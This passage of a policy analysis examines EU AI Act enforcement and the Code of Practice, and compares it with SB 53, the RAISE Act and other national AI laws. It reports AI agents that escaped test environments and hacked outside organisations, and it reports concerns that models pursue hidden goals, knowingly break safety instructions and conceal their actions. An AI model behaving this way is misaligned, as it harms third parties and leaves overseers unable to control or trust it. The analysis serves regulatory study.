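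As a remedy, they proposed that the Commission give the Code general validity, making it the official way to assess compliance even for companies that had not signed. The Omnibus has since removed that power, which weakens the Commission's position the next time companies threaten not to sign.

### What signing gives, and who signed

Press reports said that signatories would gain "legal certainty", and the Commission promises "more legal certainty and trust", but neither phrase means that a company which follows the Code automatically complies with the Act. The Code's opening page says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) concludes that the Code provides no presumption of conformity.

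Under Article 55, only companies that follow a harmonised standard receive a presumption of conformity, which would oblige the authorities to assume that a company meets the law until someone shows otherwise. Signatories of the Code have weaker protection, because they may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance but the AI Office can still find that they did not comply.

Signing the Code has clearer practical advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Other companies must report what they do instead and are expected to explain why it is sufficient, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses these benefits for the others. Signatories can withdraw at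 any time.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The March letter had contained the opposite objection, that the drafters were narrowing the law. Both objections have some basis, because the Code's provisions on rights are weaker than the negotiators wanted and its provisions on outside evaluation go further than Article 55. People with opposite aims can therefore argue that unelected drafters changed what Parliament had agreed.

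xAI signed the safety chapter alone. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) announced the decision on 31 July, two days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. For frontier-risk experts this was nearly as good as a full signature, because the other chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The first 26 full signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed observed that no Chinese company was among them.

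In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. The number was lower than at the start, and the Commission did not explain why. Anthropic and the five large companies named above were all on the list. Meta was still not on it, nor were DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers. Article 55 binds these companies if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but they have not promised to let outsiders evaluate it. Outside evaluation, the Code's best improvement on the Act, is therefore least assured among developers that are already sceptical of European rules.

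### The Scientific Panel

The chairs' appointments ended with the Code. The Scientific Panel is meant to give independent experts a continuing role. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 but did not appoint the 60 members until 1 June 2026, ten months after the systemic-risk duties began to apply and two months before the Commission's enforcement powers did.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the selection rules. Every country in the EU and the associated European Economic Area must have at least one member and none may have more than three, and at least 80 per cent of the experts must come from the EU or its close neighbours. Applicants had to show expertise in a field such as model evaluation, risk assessment or cybersecurity, and to have no conflict of interest with an AI provider. Members serve for two years, and the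 Commission can renew their terms. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they publish declarations of their interests.

Several Panel members helped write the rules on which they now advise. They include Bengio, Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who were among the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter. Haas described this kind of move into permanent institutions, although the rules on nationality and breadth of expertise kept any single school of thought from filling the Panel.

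The Panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal notice that it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or belongs in the systemic-risk class although the Commission has not put it there. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members and must include reasons and the relevant facts. It allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model, ask its provider for changes or designate it as posing systemic risk. The Panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company if at least a third of the members agree, but the AI Office may refuse. Individual members can carry out evaluations for the Office.

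There is no public sign that the Panel has issued an alert, and the European Commission's page about the Panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none. The page does record a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people had lost control of models. The agenda also covered whether humans can still monitor what models are doing, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Few official bodies have held a meeting with an agenda so close to frontier-risk experts' concerns.

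The absence of an alert after five months is weak evidence of failure, because the members first had to organise themselves and the AI Office was already aware of the best-known incidents. An alert would be most useful when the Office had missed a danger or preferred not to act. If it preferred not to act, an alert would force it to respond to a formal finding or explain why it had not. The chairs of the Code never had this power.

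### Revision and the move to standards

Delegation gave the experts a single opportunity to draft the Code, whose text will stand until someone revises it, and a lasting Panel that gives advice but does not write rules. Neither guarantees that independent experts will control the next version of the Code, because the Commission chose to let them draft the first and Article 56 does not require it to do so again.

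The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. It may propose a faster procedure for updates, and it can issue guidance on what the Code's terms mean without revising the Code. In September 2026 the Commission's main page on the Code still presented the July 2025 text and announced no revision. Each signatory can decide whether to sign an updated Code, so a stricter version could lose some current signatories.

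Companies that signed the Code also discuss it regularly in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which they formed to make sure they all apply it in the same way. Their interpretations could matter as much as a formal revision. If members agreed, for example, that a brief search for outside evaluators was sufficient, the duty would lose much of its force while its wording stayed the same, a change Jacob Hacker would call conversion. Members of the Scientific Panel could object, but the taskforce does not need their approval.

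Under the Act, the whole Code is temporary, and providers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard for their duties is published. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act, like other EU product-safety law, was designed to work mainly through such standards. European standards organisations such as CEN write them. If they are as late as they were with the standards for high-risk AI, the Code may remain in use for longer than legislators expected.

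A standard would give companies a stronger reason to comply than the Code does, because it would carry a presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. It would also move the drafting to bodies in which industry plays a large part. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement and the discretion the Act leaves to providers could weaken the limits on AI agents. The experts who shaped the Code as its appointed chairs would have to compete for influence with companies that can afford to send staff to years of technical meetings.

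Rights groups may be better placed in standard-setting than they were when the Code was drafted. As CDT pointed out, the Act lets the Commission replace a harmonised standard with its own rules if the standard does not adequately address fundamental rights. The provision does not mention loss of control or weapons, so frontier-risk experts would have to get the Commission to include those dangers in its instructions to the standards organisations.

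## Whether the European rules are enforced

A company that neglects Article 55 or the Code of Practice faces few consequences unless the European Commission acts against it. The Commission has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026, and acts through its AI Office. By early December the AI Office had demanded information from several developers, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic were close. There was no public sign that the office had inspected a model, ordered a company to change one, or fined anyone.

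The first case also raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. The answer is unclear, and it could matter more to frontier-risk experts than any fine.

### From a request for documents to a fine

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers over general-purpose models as an escalating sequence.

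| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider | Requests to several developers since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

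A request under Article 91 can cover the documents a company must draw up under Article 55 and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" (RGPD, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). A company that refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer can be fined for that alone. Christoph puts the maximum fine at 1 per cent of turnover, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets it at 3 per cent, the same as for other breaches.

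According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must consult the AI Board first.

A regulation that the Commission adopted on 20 July allows evaluators to get access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They can have as much access as the company's own employees, or more. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A company with such logs might use them to prepare its next model for the tests.

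The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous twelve months. This check makes the results more credible but could shrink an already small pool of evaluators, because the Code requires companies to hire the same kind of people.

Under Article 93, the Commission can make a company change what it does. If the company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission could restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The July regulation also has a faster procedure for urgent risks of serious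 harm, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

The Commission can fine a company under Article 101 only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must give the company at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings and can impose the fine up to five years after the conduct. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 per cent.

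Companies generally have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The extension matters less as developers replace those models, and it does not apply to models first released in 2026.

The AI Office prefers to settle problems informally. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after August, keeping its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. These dialogues can change a company's behaviour without the public knowing, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the AI Office is supervising companies effectively or doing very little.

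### Agents that left their test environments

The first case began shortly before the EU's new powers to enforce the AI Act took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 30 July 2026) quoted a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, that Europe's response to the Hugging Face breach had been "silence".

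Frontier-risk experts had long warned about this kind of event. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, announced its assessment of the OpenAI incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, said researchers had identified three conditions that could lead humans to lose control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, enough ability to act on that goal, and surroundings that failed to stop it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

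The UN group's immediate explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. A regulator can check how a company secures its tests, but it would struggle to act on the graver concern because nobody can reliably show that a model has no hidden goals.

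### Two rounds of requests

Press reports give different dates, between August and October, for the AI Office's first formal requests. The Commission's statements indicate there were two rounds.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on 26 August that the Commission had that week used its new powers for the first time, requesting information from some developers of the most advanced models. She did not name the developers. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

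The Commission asked how these companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they use outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after its public release. Article 55 does not require outside evaluation, which companies promise only by signing the Code. The AI Office therefore used its first requests partly to check one of the Code's main improvements on the Act.

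Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

The second round concerned the escaped agents. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

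The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, confirms that these requests were about "recent loss-of-control incidents". The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Members of the Scientific Panel had contributed questions since a special meeting on 9 October, so the AI Office must have sent at least some of these requests in October or later.

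Virkkunen told the Panel at that special meeting, according to Constantin, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide and covered three topics. One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring. She had described the same topics to Euractiv in August, so press reports that linked the Dublin speech to the incidents seem to have confused the two rounds of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic may have received requests in both rounds.

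On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or that the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation would mainly start the procedure that can end in a fine, since the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models without one. Opening it would not mean that either company had broken the law.

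### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Both incidents happened during tests. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, to leave developers free to experiment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority.

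The Commission's best argument is Article 55, which requires a company to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The reference to development would have little purpose if the Act covered nothing before release. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and those that signed the Code have promised to test for dangerous capabilities before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

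The two provisions could be compatible. On one reading, a model that never leaves the laboratory is exempt, but once a company releases a model, the Commission can examine how the company assessed the model's risks beforehand. The Commission could not punish a company merely because a model escaped during testing, but it could treat the escape as evidence that the company's assessment or security was inadequate.

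Article 2 does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The Commission might argue that a test met this description once an agent entered another organisation's computers. The companies could reply that in the Act the phrase refers to trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and that neither of them had planned one.

Timing may matter as much as these arguments. The exemption covers only activity before release, so it would not protect a test of a model that customers could already use. The dates could help OpenAI, which disclosed its breach in July, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. That power began on 2 August, so a fine would be easier to justify for weak security that continued after that date than for a single event before it. If a company challenged a fine, the EU's Court of Justice would make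 the final decision.

A broad exemption would be most damaging to frontier-risk experts on loss of control. This danger may first appear inside a developer, where staff test models before final safeguards are in place and use them to help build their successors. If a company kept its most dangerous model for internal use, the AI Act might never apply to that model. The Code covers AI systems that create or improve other AI models, but a company could argue that this provision protects the public only from models it intends to release.

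The experts would lose less influence over the risk that outsiders use a model for weapons or cyberattacks. That risk grows when more people can use the model, and a released model would fall under the Act whatever happened to the exemption.

If the companies' reading of the Act prevailed, its controls would not apply during training. The non-binding accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September does cover training, so it would go further than European law in this respect. European legislators could change this only by amending the Act, and opponents of Article 55 could use the amending bill to try to weaken that article.

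### Staff and technical capacity

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The team for regulation and compliance had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38, so about half of the Office worked in the two teams most involved in enforcing the model rules. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen had told Parliament in June that the safety team employed more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

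Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement. She wanted them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 new positions in the same two teams during 2027, which would increase their combined staff by more than half. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even with the new positions, the teams would be well short of that number.

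The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is much larger. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it had about 250 employees in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. That is more than twice the size of the AI Office's whole safety team a year later. The institute has also hired faster, although Britain has no equivalent law for it to implement. One person quoted by Transformer explained that the AI Office has to find specialists with European citizenship who are willing to move to Brussels.

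The two bodies are only partly comparable because they do different work. The British institute concentrates on research and testing, while the AI Office also needs lawyers who can write decisions that will withstand a court challenge. The AI Office can also draw on other bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos.

A team of this size can read the replies of two companies. It would find it much harder to test every leading model itself, particularly when developers release several a year and the Digital Omnibus also requires the AI Office to supervise chatbots and online platforms. The staff shortage therefore threatens evaluations more than information requests. If the AI Office cannot evaluate models, it will have to rely on what companies tell it. Frontier-risk experts wanted outside testing to end that reliance.

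### Policy drift or a regulator starting work

The Commission's early enforcement of the AI Act does not seem to fit policy drift, in which it would be expected to leave its new powers unused or use them only where nobody powerful would object. It used Article 91 within four weeks. It then replaced voluntary disclosure with formal demands to two of the best-known American developers, about a risk that is much harder to measure than most. When enforcement began, the Commission also listed loss of control among the systemic risks it would supervise (Fortune, 2026).

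The Commission made its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic despite American pressure. In July, after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". His threat could still influence whether the Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic, since an investigation would attract much more attention in Washington than the requests.

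The Commission's pace also looks normal for a new regulator. Christoph compares it with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and against several other companies later, but none of the cases led to a fine in the first year. An AI Act investigation that opened in December or January would roughly match that schedule, with a smaller team.

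However, the requests do not show that European enforcement has made any model safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to improve their security after embarrassing breaches, and the Commission has not published their replies. It would be reasonable to call this drift if the Commission accepted vague assurances, or never evaluated a model because it lacked staff. The evidence so far better fits a regulator that has started with the least intrusive of its powers.

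The case also supports the events view, because both rounds of safety requests followed the summer's incidents. We cannot know whether the AI Office would have sent them without those incidents. The copyright requests are better evidence of routine enforcement, since they followed months of incomplete disclosure rather than a sudden scandal. However, they concern a duty that matters much less to frontier-risk experts.

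Because the law was binding, the Commission could demand more and threaten a fine when the companies' voluntary documents proved insufficient after the incidents. The US government had no comparable reporting duty to rely on when Mythos appeared.

Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". The sixth month ends on 2 February 2027. If the Commission has neither opened an investigation by then nor explained why the companies' replies were satisfactory, the evidence of drift will be stronger.

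## Whether statutes lasted better than executive policy elsewhere

The AI Act has outlasted Biden's executive order, but legal form is not the only difference between the two cases. The White House changed hands in January 2025, while Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as president of the Commission. Article 55 of the Act also falls mainly on foreign firms, whereas American politicians were regulating some of their own country's most valuable companies. Any of these differences could explain why only one policy survived, and two cases are too few to show which one did.

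Other governments are useful comparisons because they share some of these conditions and differ in others. California and New York passed statutes covering the same companies while Trump was president. South Korea passed a statute and then elected a president from the opposition. Britain set up a testing body without a statute, and Canada drafted a law that its parliament never passed.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

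California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that made it similar to California's law. The RAISE Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

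| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Those that meet both of the same tests |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
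| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both laws use the 10^26 figure from Biden's reporting duty, so the two states restored part of what Trump had revoked. But they leave developers a lot of freedom. According to the California State Assembly's summary of SB 53, companies must describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Each company chooses what its framework contains. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied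 this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor because it requires little more than that companies adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

The penalties are also small. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent.

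SB 53 goes further than the AI Act in one respect. According to the National Law Review, it requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Act might not apply at all to a model that is used only inside the company that developed it.

Even so, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the first major incident of this kind, SB 53 did not require the company to report it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is probably because most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training.

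California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes a case based on public nuisance and deceptive claims about safety. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and public information. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53. California seems to have relied on older, more general laws, which Bonta could have used even if frontier-risk experts had won nothing in the state.

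### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state laws, and so can a federal agency acting within powers Congress gave it, but a president cannot do so with an executive order alone.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition for certain federal broadband money, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Frontier-risk experts benefited from this vote but were only a small part of the alliance behind it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the ban, was concerned about children's safety online and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Many governors, including Republicans, objected to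 losing power. State AI laws therefore had a large and varied group of defenders, which Article 55 lacks.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California was the most exposed because it had enacted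 more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

The administration made two further attempts in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, invited comments on a draft statement that federal rules already preempt conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

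Members of Congress tried to combine preemption of state laws with federal safety rules. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would have required large developers to address catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

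Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit preemption to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are central subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so even this narrower preemption could seriously weaken both laws. In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed preempting only weaker state laws and leaving stricter ones in force. If Congress accepted her proposal, a federal statute would add to the protection in other states without removing any in California.

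By early December 2026 none of these efforts had overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress had passed no preemption statute, the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and Broadband Breakfast listed a court ruling on the administration's legal theories as something still to watch for. States had also kept passing laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a law on independent organisations that verify AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported California's measures and a software trade association opposed them.

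The two laws survived a hostile president because the federal government and the states hold separate powers and because Congress failed to agree on a replacement. Trump could not revoke SB 53 because it was a state law, and the same conditions would have protected an order by Governor Newsom almost as well. Neither state's government turned against its own law the way the federal government turned against Biden's order. The laws' survival therefore does not show that a statute lasts longer than an executive order.

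### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado's own politicians did give way. Their 2024 AI Act mainly addressed discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations, and the legislature postponed it before it took effect. Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

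As with the Digital Omnibus, the rules that were rolled back affected a wide range of local employers and lenders, while SB 53 affects only a few developers. But those developers are local too. According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. A government can therefore keep rules on frontier AI even when its own industry bears the cost, at least if the rules cost as little to follow as SB 53 does.

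### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. Opposition candidate Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025 and promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. His government left the act in place, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

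Much of the act promotes the AI industry. It also regulates "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, and requires labels on AI-generated content. Frontier-risk experts would be most interested in a separate requirement that developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

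The science ministry then promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death. A company that ignored the act would therefore probably not be fined before January 2027.

The text survived a change of president while the government postponed enforcement, as the slower-decline view predicts for statutes. However, regulators often allow a grace period for new laws, as the EU did for general-purpose models. It would be much better evidence of decline if the ministry extended the grace period after companies had had a year to prepare.

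### Britain's institute and Canada's bill

Britain's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute within its science department in November 2023, and ministers could have closed it without a vote in Parliament. Labour took power in July 2024. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, had it focus more on crime and national security, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration made a similar change to the American institute four months later.

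The institute continued its main work. It also remained interested in loss of control, launching a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. This is good evidence that an expert body can last without a statute when both main parties find it useful and companies do not find it burdensome. But the institute cannot require developers to do anything, and the government has not enacted the binding rules that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised for the companies building the most powerful models.

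Canada tried to start with a statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. A committee was still examining the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and suspended Parliament. The suspension ended all unfinished bills. Trudeau's party won the next election under Mark Carney, whose AI minister, Evan Solomon, emphasized economic benefits more and declined to revive the bill as it stood.

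Canada's AI bill died for reasons unrelated to AI, two weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. It had been in Parliament for two and a half years and had protected no one. An executive order would have taken effect at once, an advantage that supporters of binding law tend to overlook. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024 without a statute, outlasted the bill.

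### What the cases have in common

| Case | Legal form | Did the government become less sympathetic? | Rules | Institutions | Expert access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State statute | Federal government yes, state government no | In force | An existing emergency office receives reports | High: an expert group's report shaped the law |
| New York, RAISE Act | State statute | Federal government yes, state government no | Softened at signing; begin in January 2027 | A new office in the financial regulator | Unclear |
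| Colorado, AI Act | State statute | Federal government yes, state government partly | Replaced by a weaker law | None created for the purpose | Rights groups lost ground |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | National statute | Partly | In force, with fines suspended | The act gives the safety institute a legal basis | Unclear |
| Britain, AI Security Institute | Executive body | Partly | No binding rules to lose | Kept its work under a new name | Continued inside the institute |
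| Canada, AI and Data Act | Bill that never passed | Yes, after the bill lapsed | None | The safety institute survived | Low: few safety specialists on a later task force |

The California and New York rows support the binding-law view if it means that a policy lasts when many people must agree to end it. The Canadian row also fits, because a bill lacks this protection. Colorado and Britain count against the simpler view that statutes outlast executive policy, because Colorado's statute did not last and Britain's executive body did.

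South Korea and Colorado fit the slower-decline view best. New York fits it partly, because legislators passed a stricter RAISE Act in June 2025 and then accepted a weaker one before any company had to comply.

California offers the best support for the events view. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for shutting down a model (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Neither SB 53 nor a change of governor can explain that reversal. Britain is a problem for the events view, because its institute kept working through 2025, before any alarming incident had given ministers a new reason to support it.

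Putting a policy in statute seems to matter more for rules than for institutions. Testing bodies survived in Britain, Canada and the United States without a statute of their own. Among these cases, developers have a lasting duty only where a legislature passed a law.

### The selection problem

Adding more cases of the same kind would not fix these comparisons, because politicians can usually pass a statute only if it has broad support, and a policy with broad support is likely to last whatever its legal form. Biden used an executive order partly because Congress had not agreed on a law. If that disagreement also made the order easy to revoke, the order was short-lived partly because its support was weak, and not only because of its legal form.

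SB 53 is an example of this selection. Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards by model size without considering where people used the model. He then convened an expert group, and Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributes SB 53's main provisions to the group's recommendations. The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 was narrower than earlier proposals, which had included a kill switch and third-party audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 itself after industry lobbying.

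New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have imposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments cut the penalties by 90% and dropped the ban. Both laws had therefore lost the provisions companies most disliked before they faced any challenge.

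One way to separate the effect of legal form from that of political support is to look at statutes with weak support and executive policies with strong support. Colorado had a statute that its own governor doubted, and it did not last. Britain had an executive body that both main parties supported, and it lasted. The outcome followed support in both cases, which suggests that a simple comparison of statutes with executive policies exaggerates the effect of legal form. Two cases cannot prove this, particularly as Colorado's law was not mainly about frontier risk.

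The periods covered are also very short. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the RAISE Act does not yet apply. Thrower's study of executive orders, by comparison, covered more than seven decades. The six cases in the table also amount to fewer than six separate tests, because they influenced one another. New York modelled its final text on California's law, and many of the same companies lobbied in both states.

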